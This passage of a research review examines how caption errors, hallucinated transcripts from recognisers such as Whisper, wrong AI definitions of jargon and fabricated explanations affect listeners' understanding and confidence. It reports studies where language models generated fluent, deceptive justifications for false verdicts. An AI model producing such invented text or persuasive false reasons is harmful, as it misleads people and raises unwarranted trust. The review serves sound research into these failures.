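Caption errors also affect people who can hear the speaker. In *Lost in Transcription*, Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman (2026) played 207 American adults one-minute extracts from recorded talks. Each person saw one talk with accurate captions and another with Google Meet's captions, which got nearly a third of the words wrong. On a five-point scale, the errors lowered the average rating of the speaker from about 3.9 to 3.5 and of the content from about 4.2 to 3.8. Viewers thought the speaker was less clear and less knowledgeable when the captions contained errors.

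Kadoma and colleagues used an AI voice tool to give each speaker either an Indian or an American accent, and errors lowered opinions of the speaker equally with both accents. In practice, some speakers may still suffer more, because speech recognisers make more errors with some accents than with others. The experiment measured opinions, not comprehension. Its result contradicts a 2024 study by Seoyoung Kim and colleagues, which found that subtitle errors did not change viewers' opinions. Kadoma and colleagues think their experiment could detect the effect because it kept the speaker's appearance and delivery constant.

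People listening in a second language may need captions most when an accent is unfamiliar, which is also when a speech recogniser may do worst. In 2019 Chan, Kruger and Doherty compared automatic and corrected subtitles in first- and second-language teaching, and Kadoma and colleagues cite that work as evidence that errors make talks harder to understand. For *LINC*, Gautam and Jasim (2025) surveyed 64 researchers in the US who speak English as a second language, and 14 of them named accents as a significant obstacle in meetings. Gautam and Jasim then built a tool that transcribes and translates meetings live, and tried it with six teams of three in simulated research meetings. Participants said it improved their understanding, but the evidence comes from surveys and interviews.

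### Text that changes after it appears

Live tools often revise words they have already displayed, because they guess at the wording before the sentence is over. Translation makes this worse. *MeetDot* (2021) describes a videoconferencing tool that retranslates the transcript from scratch each time the recogniser extends or revises it, so captions often change while people are reading them. The text becomes stable once the system is no longer processing the audio behind it, as Macháček and Bojar (2020) explain in *Presenting Simultaneous Translation in Limited Space*.

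Engineers call this flicker. *Re-Translation Strategies For Long Form, Simultaneous, Spoken Language Translation* (2019) measures it as erasure, the number of words a tool has to delete from the end of one version before it can write the next:

erasure = words in the old version − words in the opening that both versions share

If a caption changes from "The model's recall notice was" to "The model's recall fell from 91", the first three words stay and the last two are deleted, so the erasure is two. If the first word had changed, the erasure would have been five, because every word from the first change onward counts as deleted. Dividing the total erasure over a talk by the length of the final text gives a score that can be compared between systems.

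The paper describes flicker as potentially irritating and distracting, and *MeetDot* links it to high cognitive load. By 2023, Xingyu Liu and colleagues were modelling text stability in live captions. *Improving Stability in Simultaneous Speech Translation* (2023) introduced a limit on how many words a translation system may revise. Other remedies make the tool wait before it displays or updates anything, which replaces flicker with delay.

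Javorský and colleagues tested whether flicker reduces comprehension and found little sign that it does. Viewers answered 33% of questions correctly with flickering subtitles and 36% when the final wording appeared as early as the first guess would have. The difference was not statistically significant, though 14 people are too few to rule out a modest effect. No real tool could produce the second kind of subtitles, because the final wording can depend on words that haven't been spoken yet.

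The researchers also compared early text that flickers with stable text that arrives late, which is a more realistic comparison. Viewers with almost no German did slightly better with the stable text (34% against 30%). Those who knew some German did better with the flickering text (59% against 40%), but this rests on only seven results, and neither difference was significant. The pattern is still plausible, because someone who half understands the speech glances at the subtitles for a missing word and needs it immediately. Thompson and colleagues' hard-of-hearing viewers similarly wanted text that matched the sound. A single setting for stability is unlikely to suit both groups.

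### Speech that nobody said

A misheard word often still resembles the original. When the recogniser in Thompson and colleagues' study wrote "Tick Tock", most readers could probably work out that the speaker meant TikTok. An invented sentence doesn't correspond to anything the speaker said, so readers who try to make sense of it are at best wasting their effort.

For *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 short recordings through Whisper in 2023 and confirmed hallucinations in 187 of them. The speakers retold fairy tales, described pictures or talked about their lives, and some had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. To find likely hallucinations, the researchers transcribed each recording twice, because invented text usually changed between runs while real speech stayed much the same. When one speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut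 butter", Whisper added text about combining softened butter in a mixing bowl to the first transcript and text about dipping sticks in egg wash to the second.

Either continuation would look natural in a recipe. Context helps readers correct a misheard word, but here it makes the hallucination more believable, and a live reader sees only one of the two versions. Other hallucinations are easier to suspect, such as a passage about killing people in a story about a boy and an umbrella. Hallucinations were more common for people whose speech contained longer pauses, as it often does with aphasia. People with aphasia also get more ordinary errors. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, tested six commercial services using transcripts from October 2023, and all six had word error rates 6 to 10 percentage points higher for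 people with aphasia than for a control group.

*Calm-Whisper* (2025) argues that reviewers can recognise and filter out most text that a model invents during speech. But reviewers have time to check the text and may have the recording, while a deaf person reading live captions has no time to check and no usable audio. Invented text is also hard to detect automatically, even with the correct transcript. In *HALAS*, researchers scored how close each piece of text was in meaning to what the speaker had said, and the scores for hallucinations and other text overlapped substantially.

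Newer measurements of how often recognisers invent speech differ widely, mostly because researchers test different audio and count different things. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) played 42 clips of quiet background noise to a widely used version of Whisper. The model wrote words for 61.9% of the clips, and produced output for all of them if a lone full stop counts. For music, it wrote words 97% of the time. According to *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), three other recent recognisers wrote text for 25% to 29% of files that contained only noise. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) reports much lower rates, between 0.003% and 1.8%, on standard recordings of people speaking.

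For a live tool, the rate therefore depends heavily on how often it processes audio with no speech. Zolkepli also searched existing collections of recordings for two obvious signs of invented text: long repetitions, and words where a voice detector found no speech. He found them in 0.01% of clips of carefully read speech, 2.9% of clips from meetings with distant microphones and 55% of clips of noisy YouTube audio. This method would miss invented sentences that appeared while someone was talking, the kind readers are most likely to believe.

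Training a model to stay silent can replace hallucinations with omissions. One version of Whisper, adapted for Malay with training that included audio without speech, produced words for only 16.7% of quiet clips. But it transcribed only 41% of short spoken phrases, compared with 70% for the model it was adapted from, and produced nothing for 58% of clips of repeated speech. Zolkepli got better results by also training on recordings in which a voice says the stock phrases that Whisper tends to invent. His best model produced words for 2.4% of the quiet clips and transcribed 83% of the spoken phrases, although it still produced words for nearly half of a larger set of real recordings without voices. These studies all measured the software's output, so the effect on readers' comprehension is only inferred from examples.

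### Wrong definitions

A wrong definition can confuse people for longer than a wrong word. Someone at the engineer's meeting who believes "recall" means a withdrawal from sale will misunderstand that sentence and probably every later one that uses the word, even if the captions have no further errors.

*De-jargonizing Science for Journalists with GPT-4* (Nishal, Lee and Diakopoulos, 2024) tested how often GPT-4 wrongly defined difficult terms from 64 computer science papers. Two of the researchers checked the definitions. When the model had only the paper's abstract, 3.4% of the definitions were wrong. The share was slightly higher when it was given relevant passages from the full paper. In seven cases both methods failed because the model mistook a specific name for a general idea. For example, it explained CodeContests, a dataset for testing programs, as a kind of event, which a reader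 new to the field would have little reason to doubt.

An error rate of 3.4% would mean about four wrong definitions in every five talks with the longer glossary in Song and colleagues' experiment, which had about 23 terms per talk. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different systems and material. Nishal and colleagues worked with written abstracts and did not test readers, so their figures show how often definitions are wrong, but not how much comprehension people lose when they read a wrong one during a talk.

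## Why can a fabricated explanation make people more confident?

At the engineer's meeting, a listener who had caught the percentages might have doubted the tag "product recall" if the term explainer had shown nothing else. The full card, with its invented safety fault, reads as though someone had checked it, and may leave her more confident in the wrong tag than the tag alone would have.

The argument for expecting this has three steps:

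1. People treat the presence, length and fluency of reasons as evidence that an answer is correct.
2. A language model can supply long, fluent reasons for a false answer as easily as for a true one.
3. So an explanation can raise people's confidence without making them right more often.

None of the experiments below used a live tool. In the main ones, people worked through written questions at their own pace, so the results are only indirect evidence about someone who has five seconds to read a card.

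### Having a reason at all

People give weight even to poor reasons. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1978 study by Langer and colleagues in which people were more likely to agree to a request if it came with a reason, even a trivial or nonsensical one.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same holds for AI answers. They gave 308 American adults eight hard questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer that the researchers had prepared and attributed to an invented chatbot, "Theta". Half of these answers were wrong. In the table, accepting an answer means submitting the same one as Theta, and confidence is how sure people were of their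 submitted answer, from 1 to 7.

| What came with Theta's answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Confidence when Theta was right | Confidence when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 4.55 | 4.92 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.26 | 5.47 |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.50 | 5.43 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.83 | 5.61 |

Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 percentage points and of wrong answers by almost 5, and they raised confidence in both. People rated how well Theta's explanations justified its answers at 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. Explanations also made people less inclined to ask a follow-up question, and for wrong answers the share who would have asked one fell from 65% to 28%. In a meeting, this drop in questions could do more harm than the change in acceptance,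 because asking is one of the few checks a listener has.

Across Theta's right and wrong answers, people got 47.7% of the questions right with an explanation and 44.5% with a bare answer, because explanations also led them to accept more of the right answers. Explanations reduced accuracy only on the questions Theta got wrong. The 78% acceptance of bare wrong answers overstates how much people relied on Theta. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of their pilot participants answered correctly, so many people would probably have given the same wrong answer without Theta.

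Links to sources cut acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points, although 189 of the 308 people never opened one. Adding an explanation to the links undid most of that benefit. People were still more confident when a wrong answer had links, but some of that confidence was justified because some of them had rejected the answer.

### Longer explanations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people how likely it was that a language model had answered a question correctly. The questions were either trivia or multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. For 179 participants, the researchers varied the length of the explanation. Long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words and short ones 24 to 34, while the barest contained only something like "I am sure that the answer is [A]." People were more confident in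 answers with short explanations than in bare answers, and most confident in those with long explanations.

The extra words did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this with a score called the area under the curve (AUC), which compares every right answer with every wrong one:

AUC = pairs in which the right answer got the higher confidence / all pairs

Suppose someone rates two right answers 90% and 60%, and two wrong answers 80% and 50%. There are four ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, and the right answer has the higher rating in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing would give about 0.5. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, a difference too small to show that length made them worse. The models' internal confidence, which people could not see, had an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78.

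People were much less confident in an answer that began "I am not sure". When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's confidence was closer to the model's real accuracy. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, presumably because knowing that an answer is doubtful does not tell you the right one.

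Neither experiment varied fluency on its own, so the evidence for its effect is weaker than for presence and length.

### Do people read the explanation?

An explanation can be persuasive even if people barely read it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) had 283 people predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. The AI was right in 11 of 15 cases. Some participants got no explanation, while others got one that showed which facts about the student had counted most, using highlighting in the data table, a bar chart or written text.

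The researchers hid an instruction in one of the explanations to test whether people were paying attention, and 87% missed it. That explanation came with the easiest case in the set, and the AI agreed with their first choice, so they had little reason to read on. But they were quick in general, taking a median of 5.9 seconds to make the final decision.

When the AI disagreed with someone's first choice, the odds of switching to its answer, compared with no explanation, were about 6.5 times as high with a text explanation and 4.9 times as high with a bar chart. Highlighting had no significant effect, even though it conveyed the same kind of information. These estimates are very imprecise (the true figure for text could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 22), but they suggest people responded partly to the format.

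People new to AI who saw text explanations switched to the AI's advice in 73.3% of cases when it was wrong and 76.7% when it was right. The explanations persuaded them but hardly helped them tell good advice from bad. Experienced users who saw text explanations switched in 36.9% of cases when the advice was wrong and 51.1% when it was right, which suggests better judgement, though they also rejected nearly half of the good advice. With bar charts, experienced users switched more often when the advice was wrong (59.0%) than when it was right (53.0%). The researchers did not test these subgroup differences statistically, and they counted people as experienced if they said they were familiar with AI.

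The texts and bar charts accurately reported what had weighed most in the model's calculation, including when its prediction was wrong. So even an accurate explanation of how the software reached a wrong answer can mislead people.

### Reasons for either side

Language models readily produce arguments for whichever answer they are given. Danry and colleagues created their study materials by giving GPT-3 a news headline and having it complete either "This is TRUE because…" or "This is FALSE because…", regardless of whether the headline was true. In the final set, explanations for the wrong verdict did not differ significantly from those for the right one in length, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity, so those features would not have helped a reader tell them apart. The researchers had filtered the explanations for quality, though, so the comparison does not show that a model's first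 attempts would be equally good for right and wrong verdicts.

A model can also generate a false reason to doubt a correct answer. Steyvers and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together, and it correctly chose velocity. When told to sound unsure, it generated an explanation that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

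*Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that a model's arguments for or against an answer to a common-sense question made the answer seem more or less plausible to people, based on 3,000 ratings of 200 question-and-answer pairs. If such arguments can sway people on everyday matters, they may have more effect on a newcomer reading about a technical term.

However, false answers are slightly harder to defend than true ones. Three of the 12 explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers contradicted themselves, while none of the 12 for right answers did. One, about Brazil, answered "yes" but then put the country's population at 213 million, about half of the continent's 430 million. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The lower figure comes from only three questions.

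Danry and colleagues similarly found that misleading explanations of false headlines were less effective when the stated reason did not logically support the verdict. For true headlines that the AI called false, bad logic made no significant difference.

Fabricated explanations sometimes contain clues that they are false, but the text in a live tool may be too short to include any. Readers could see the contradiction about Brazil because the explanation contained two numbers. On a one-line card about a manufacturer withdrawing a product, there is nothing else that could contradict the claim.

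### Deliberate deception and accidental fabrication

In their main experiment, Danry and colleagues measured how much more a wrong AI verdict changes people's beliefs when it comes with a false explanation. The 589 participants rated statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw the AI's verdict and could then change their rating. A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false news headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a false explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72.

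The researchers had told the model which verdict to defend, whereas a term explainer that misreads "recall" makes the mistake without being told to. The reader sees a verdict and a reason in both cases, so adding the reason should have a similar effect. Steyvers and colleagues' results support this. They did not tell their models to give wrong answers, but the models still got about half of the selected multiple-choice questions wrong. The models also explained their answers, and people tended to overestimate how often the answers were right.

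The size of the effect may be different in live tools. Danry and colleagues ranked several explanations for each headline and kept the best, as a propagandist might, while a live tool normally shows the first one it generates. They also found that misleading explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, but they had not planned this comparison. The difference may be partly because people who already believe a true headline can't raise their rating much when the AI confirms it.

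People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were no more resistant to the false explanations. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were slightly more likely than others to believe a false headline about it when the AI explained why it was supposedly true. The researchers suggest overconfidence as the reason, but they did not test what people actually knew. Trust in AI predicted how far people followed wrong verdicts, but not how much more they were swayed when the AI added an explanation, so sceptical users may still be vulnerable to a plausible one.

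### Feeling that you understand

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. After they saw the model's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. They first made predictions without explanations, so practice may account for some of the extra confidence. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that adding written explanations to charts of an AI's decisions made people feel they understood the decisions better, which partly accounted for an increase in trust. People rated their own understanding and trust, so these results don't show whether their comprehension improved.

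*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) comes closer to testing fabricated explanations. Participants saw either the model's reasoning trace (the text it produces while working towards an answer) or a justification generated independently afterwards. They rated the independent justifications the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although these had played no part in reaching it. They found the reasoning traces helpful only 56.5% of the time. The more convincing an explanation was, the worse people were at detecting wrong answers.

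People can also overestimate what they have learned from good explanations. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) had 67 people judge whether news items, each a headline with a picture, were real. In each of three sessions over four weeks, they judged some items alone, discussed them with a chatbot and judged them again, then judged new items without help. The chatbot raised accuracy on the discussed items by about 21 percentage points. But accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in the first session. Nearly all of the decline came from fake items that people took to be real.

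MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* reports that roughly a quarter of participants felt they were getting better at spotting false news while their performance fell. These 18 people doubted the chatbot at first and later credited it with teaching them. One complained in the first session that it didn't cite its sources, but by week 4 said it had taught them to cross-reference credible ones. However, the researchers measured the decline across all 67 participants, so some of the 18 may have improved.

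The decline is hard to interpret because the study had no comparison group without AI, and people may have been tired or bored by the third session. Accuracy at the start of each session, before anyone used the chatbot, fell by a non-significant 6.8 points, which suggests that at least part of the larger drop was temporary. The researchers had removed the items that the chatbot misjudged, so the explanations people saw were mostly sound. The study is evidence about people's confidence in their own skill, but it does not show how fabricated explanations affect that confidence.

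MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?* attributes the problem to chatbots that give the answer away, and recommends ones that ask guiding questions. The evidence for this is weak. Guiding questions correlated with better detection of fake items afterwards, without AI help (r = 0.29), but the researchers examined many conversational strategies, so a few such correlations could arise by chance.

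### Advisers backed by an organisation

People may take an explanation more seriously when it comes through their employer, hospital or airline. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, June 2026) reviews the evidence on how people handle false information from such systems. The review found few direct studies and relies mostly on evidence from ordinary chatbots and simulated advice. It is still unclear whether an organisation's name makes people less careful.

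The review distinguishes between suspecting that an answer may be wrong, checking it, and relying on it. Someone can suspect an error and still go along with the answer, or check and fail to find the error. Nearly every study measured reliance, but only two of the 18 in the review's main table examined suspicion, so it is often unclear whether people who accepted a false answer never doubted it or doubted it but had no way to check. These problems need different remedies in a live tool, because a warning is of little use to a listener who already suspects an error but cannot hear the speaker.

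Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make an answer easier to check, while an explanation may make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. General warnings had weak and mixed effects. In one study, telling medical students that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how much they followed its diagnostic advice. Describing where a particular system tends to fail seemed more promising. For example, a meeting assistant could warn that it often misreads everyday words that also have a technical meaning, though the review covers no test of such warnings in live tools.

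A warning may not protect an organisation legally either. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its website chatbot, even though the correct information appeared elsewhere on the site.

### When explanations help

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that explanations helped people both accept an AI's right answers and reject its wrong ones. Participants answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. When they saw only the AI's answer, they agreed with 62.5% of its right answers and avoided its mistake in 27.5% of the cases where it was wrong. When they also saw explanations written by a language model, these figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%. Their overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%, above the model's own 60%.

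The kind of question probably explains the difference from Kim and colleagues' results. An LSAT question includes the passage or argument, so a careful reader can check the explanation against it and see where the reasoning fails. Someone who doesn't know how many people live in Brazil has nothing to check the explanation against. A definition of an unfamiliar term is more like the question about Brazil. Even on the LSAT questions, people who saw explanations accepted more than half of the AI's mistakes.

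Explanations can also help people who trust the AI too little. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had laypeople answer science questions and doctors make diagnoses from written symptoms. Each person worked through 30 problems with advice from a simulated assistant. After each problem, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. When doctors' trust was low, they rejected 68% of the assistant's correct diagnoses that differed from their own, compared with 40% at other times. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of the wrong ones, compared with 8% when it was lower.

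The researchers then matched the explanation to how much each person trusted the assistant. When trust was low, the assistant gave reasons for its answer, and people rejected fewer right answers. When trust was high, it gave reasons why its answer might be wrong, and people accepted fewer wrong answers. Together these changes reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38%. The assistant's ability to argue either side makes fabricated explanations dangerous, but it is useful here because it lets the assistant give people reasons to doubt its answer.

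It is less clear why supporting explanations help distrustful users. They may prompt people to consider the advice more carefully, as Srinivasan and Thomason propose. But the more reliable of their two simulated assistants was right 71% of the time, so the explanations could also have helped by persuading distrustful users to accept more of its advice. If that is why they helped, the same explanations would do harm whenever a tool is usually wrong about something, such as one company's product names.

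It would also be hard for a live tool to choose the right kind of explanation at each moment. Srinivasan and Thomason could not reliably infer people's trust from their behaviour, so they had to ask about it after every problem. A caption reader cannot stop to rate each line, and usually doesn't find out whether the line was right.

### What a deadline might change

Kim and colleagues' participants took about a minute per question and could open links. The researchers cite psychological work in which superficial features of an explanation influenced people more when they had little time or knowledge, as many users of live tools do. Consistent with this, Srinivasan and Thomason found that when trust was high, forcing people to pause before deciding made them less likely to accept wrong advice, although pauses did not help distrustful users accept correct advice.

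The length of an explanation may matter less in live use, because a long explanation can only impress people who have time to notice what is in it. Several viewers in Song and colleagues' experiment could not finish reading even short definitions. But Spillner and colleagues' participants decided in about six seconds without being hurried, and text explanations still changed many of their decisions.

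## Do people understand more when they correct or edit AI output as it arrives?

If a term explainer let people edit its cards, the listener at the engineer's meeting could delete the line about a safety fault and write in the machine-learning meaning of "recall". There are two opposing predictions about how this would affect her understanding of the talk.

One is that editing makes people process the content more deeply. To fix the card, she has to work out what the engineer meant, and the effort may help her understand and remember it. Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement*, draw on a similar idea from research on note-taking. Taking notes helps people learn because they have to select and organise the material, and it also gives them something to consult later. If AI writes the notes, people can still consult them but may lose the benefit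 of writing. Editing the AI's text might restore some of that benefit.

The other prediction is that editing takes attention away from the content. The engineer keeps talking while the listener types, so the listener may fix one sentence and miss the next two. The research that Chen, Ruan and colleagues review also supports this prediction. Note-taking uses attention that people need to follow a fast, dense lecture, and trying to write down every word makes this worse.

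Three studies tested people under live or nearly live conditions. One used real conversations, and the other two used recordings that participants could not pause. Only the study of captions was about correction in the strict sense of replacing something wrong with something right.

### Correcting captions word by word

In *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition*, Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann had 60 hearing people, mostly computer science undergraduates, correct the automatic captions of a German science video that lasted just over ten minutes. Participants worked in groups of three on a shared document, where the words appeared one by one in time with the sound. They could not pause the video or talk to one another. Another 15 people watched the video without captions.

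The speaker said 1,381 words, and the automatic transcript had a word error rate of 9.3%, or about 128 errors. After correction, the average error rate was 6.2%, or about 86 errors. All 20 groups improved the transcript, with final rates from 5.2% to 7.4%. The groups also reduced errors in punctuation and capital letters, though the researchers had told them to ignore those.

The editors understood less of the video than the people who only watched it. On average, they answered 4.0 questions about its content correctly, compared with 5.5 for the viewers. They also reported a much higher workload, 44.4 against 13.4 on a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. In their comments, 33 editors said they could not follow the content at all, while only nine said they could. Twenty-five editors said it was difficult or impossible to follow while they corrected an error or shortly afterwards.

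Looking for errors probably distracted the editors more than typing did. Each group removed about 42 errors overall, or 14 per person, which is one per person every 44 seconds. Even if some corrections failed or overlapped, the editors must have spent much of their time looking for errors. Twenty-two of them said they had listened and read for mistakes and had not concentrated on the content. This suggests that a better transcript would not remove the distraction entirely, because someone responsible for its accuracy has to keep checking even when there is little to correct.

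Kuhn and colleagues also tried different ways of dividing the work. In some groups, people took turns with sections of the text. In others, some members heard the sound 10 or 20 seconds late so that they could catch what the first person had missed. None of these arrangements significantly changed the error rate or the workload. Many participants liked working as a team, and 11 found it rewarding to correct mistakes, but 16 mentioned conflicts with other people's edits.

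The study cannot separate the effect of correcting captions from the effect of reading them, because the viewers had no captions and no third group read the faulty captions without editing them. The editors' comments suggest that correcting accounted for a good part of the difference between the groups. The study used only one video, with a clear professional speaker, and correcting captions for a noisy meeting would presumably be harder.

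The choice of speech recogniser mattered more than the editing. The researchers deliberately picked a transcript of average quality from ten recognisers. On the same video, the two best, Speechmatics and Whisper, had error rates of 3.7% and 4.1% without human help. Three people correcting the average transcript still left more errors than either system made.

The people who correct captions by ear are not the people who need them, so any benefit of the corrections would go to someone else. The study included 25 deaf and hard-of-hearing people, but they did not read the edited captions. They watched the video in four parts, with word error rates of about 2%, 5%, 10% and 15%, and rated how understandable each part was. They rated the 2% and 5% parts significantly higher than the other two. The edited captions had an error rate of 6.2%, which was closer to the rates readers preferred than the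 original captions' rate, so readers would probably have found the edited captions easier to understand.

These ratings did not test comprehension. Each error rate also came with a different part of the video, and the captions with fewer wrong words had fewer punctuation errors too. But readers complained about the speed of the talking in the parts with more errors, although the speaker's pace was much the same throughout. This fits what earlier studies found about errors taking up reading time.

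Kuhn and colleagues conclude that captions need editors who are not also trying to follow the event. This seems right for word-by-word correction. A student who fixes the captions for a deaf classmate may help the classmate but understand less of the lecture herself.

### Building a map of a discussion

In *MeetMap*, Chen, Yap and colleagues (2025) studied people who worked with the meaning of a conversation rather than its exact words. MeetMap is a tool for video meetings that shows a discussion as a diagram of questions, ideas, pros and cons. As people talk, AI summarises what they say on short cards and puts each card in one of these four categories.

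Ten pairs of strangers used two versions of the tool. In one, they built the map themselves by dragging the AI's cards onto a shared canvas and linking them. In the other, the AI drafted the map and they could edit it. Each pair also held a discussion on Zoom with a shared document and ordinary AI summaries. All discussions were live and lasted 30 minutes.

Fourteen of the 20 participants said they understood the discussion better and could recall it more easily after building the map themselves. Five said they had put less effort into the AI's map and found the discussion harder to recall. One of them thought this was because the AI "adds another logic to explain the conversation". Six participants said building the map took more mental effort, but neither version scored higher than the Zoom discussion on the workload questionnaire.

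All of this evidence about understanding is self-reported. The researchers did not test what anyone remembered. People who have worked hard on something may feel they know it better even if they don't.

The study mostly compared people who built a map during a conversation with people who read one, so it is a limited test of editing. When the AI drafted the map, participants tended to read it during the discussion and leave any editing until afterwards. They did not know when the AI would add something or which cards it would use, and one said this made them hesitate to change anything. This suggests that people are reluctant to edit text live when the software may be about to change it.

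Participants also tolerated more errors in the map that the AI had built. Six said that building the map themselves made them more critical of the AI's cards because they felt responsible for the result. They had to read a card and decide whether it was accurate before placing it. With the AI's map, only two participants pointed out inaccurate cards, and most of the others did not worry much about wrong links. One said the map was so easy to scan that "I don't mind some errors". The researchers did not measure the cards' accuracy, so it is unclear how many errors people overlooked in either version.

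One error turned out to be useful. A participant saw that the AI had misclassified an apparent "pro" as a "con". The participant could have moved the card, but instead asked the other person whether they had misunderstood each other and should discuss the point further. Other participants said that raising a misunderstanding through an AI-generated card felt less confrontational than challenging their partner directly.

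This kind of benefit depends on the situation. The pair could stop to talk, and the person who had made the point was there to explain it. Someone in a lecture audience can't stop the talk to ask for an explanation. The error was also easy to see because it was a single word on a card. If the card had included a made-up reason why the point was a disadvantage, the participant might have found the wrong label more convincing.

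### Short summaries and finished notes

Unlike MeetMap, the note-taking study by Chen, Ruan and colleagues tested comprehension. Thirty University of Michigan students who had difficulty taking notes watched three lectures of about nine minutes each on a large screen, with no way to replay them. During each lecture, they wrote notes in a text editor and could drag in AI-generated text from a panel beside it.

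Each student used three kinds of AI text, one for each lecture. The first was a transcript, divided into sentences or short groups of sentences. The second provided a short summary about every 15 seconds. The third provided finished notes with headings and bullet points, in blocks every minute or two. After the lecture, students took a test without their notes and then revised their answers with the notes in front of them.

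| AI text during the lecture | Average score without notes | Average score with notes | Share of inserted AI passages that students changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 11.85 | 13.29 | 26.3% |
| Short summaries | 13.88 | 15.29 | 40.0% |
| Finished notes | 10.28 | 12.12 | 8.0% |

Students did significantly better with the short summaries than with either alternative. The finished notes did not help them catch up later, even though complete notes should be the most useful for looking things up. Students scored lower when they could consult the finished notes (12.12) than when they answered from memory after using the short summaries (13.88). One student said they had expected the notes to help but could not remember where anything was.

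The students nevertheless preferred the finished notes and found them the easiest to use. They also rated the notes highest for helping them understand the lecture by reading, at 5.23 out of 7, compared with 4.83 for the summaries and 4.23 for the transcript. Only the difference between the notes and the transcript was significant. Still, the finished notes had the lowest test scores, which is a reason to be cautious about the self-reports in MeetMap.

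The last column of the table fits the prediction that editing helps. Students inserted similar amounts of AI text from the summaries and the finished notes, but changed five times as large a share of the summaries. Some described checking whether a summary contained the key point, deciding whether they needed it and fitting it into their own structure. One student admitted to "zoning out" with the finished notes. Eight students relied entirely on the AI's notes, while ten ignored them and wrote their own.

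However, the researchers did not assign some people to edit and others not to. The summaries were also shorter than the finished notes and arrived sooner, while the subject was still fresh. Either difference could have raised the scores even without any editing. One student complained that the finished notes came in "a giant chunk" that was difficult to work with.

The study also doesn't show that correcting errors helps. The researchers had checked the summaries and finished notes against the lectures beforehand, so there should have been little to correct, and most of the changes must have been to wording, length or order. The result is therefore about how much work an AI should do for a note-taker, and it may not apply to a tool that often gets things wrong.

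### Fixing words and organising ideas

The caption editors understood less, while the note-takers who edited most understood more. The most likely explanation for this apparent conflict is that the two groups did different kinds of work.

A caption editor only has to make the text match the speech, so she can change "ARC plus" to "ArcBus" without knowing what ArcBus is. Someone who turns summaries into notes has to decide which points matter and how they relate. Comprehension tests measure the same things, so this work is more likely to improve scores.

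The pace was different too. The captions contained an error about every five seconds, and the editors were supposed to find as many as they could. The note-takers changed only three or four summaries in a whole lecture, and they could ignore any that arrived at a bad moment. If a tool required people to approve every summary, much of the advantage might disappear.

The studies also used different comparisons. Kuhn and colleagues compared editors with people who just watched. Chen, Ruan and colleagues compared three kinds of AI help, with no group that only listened or took notes without AI. They reasoned that students could ignore the AI text, but ignoring it is not the same as attending a lecture without it. Short summaries may be better than finished notes but still worse than undivided attention. Both kinds of editing may therefore reduce understanding, and the note-taking study could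 not have detected this.

On this account, the effect of a correction should depend on the kind of error. Fixing a misspelled product name would teach the listener very little. Replacing a wrong definition of "recall" would make her think about what the sentence means, which could help her follow the rest of the talk. But it would also take longer, and she would have to know the right definition or work it out, so the listeners with the most to learn from making the correction would be the least able to make it. None of the three studies tested whether correcting a wrong definition or category during a talk improves comprehension.

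### Learning from an AI's mistakes

Studies of tutoring give some idea of what people can learn from wrong output when they have more time. These studies tested learning, but none involved following a live event.

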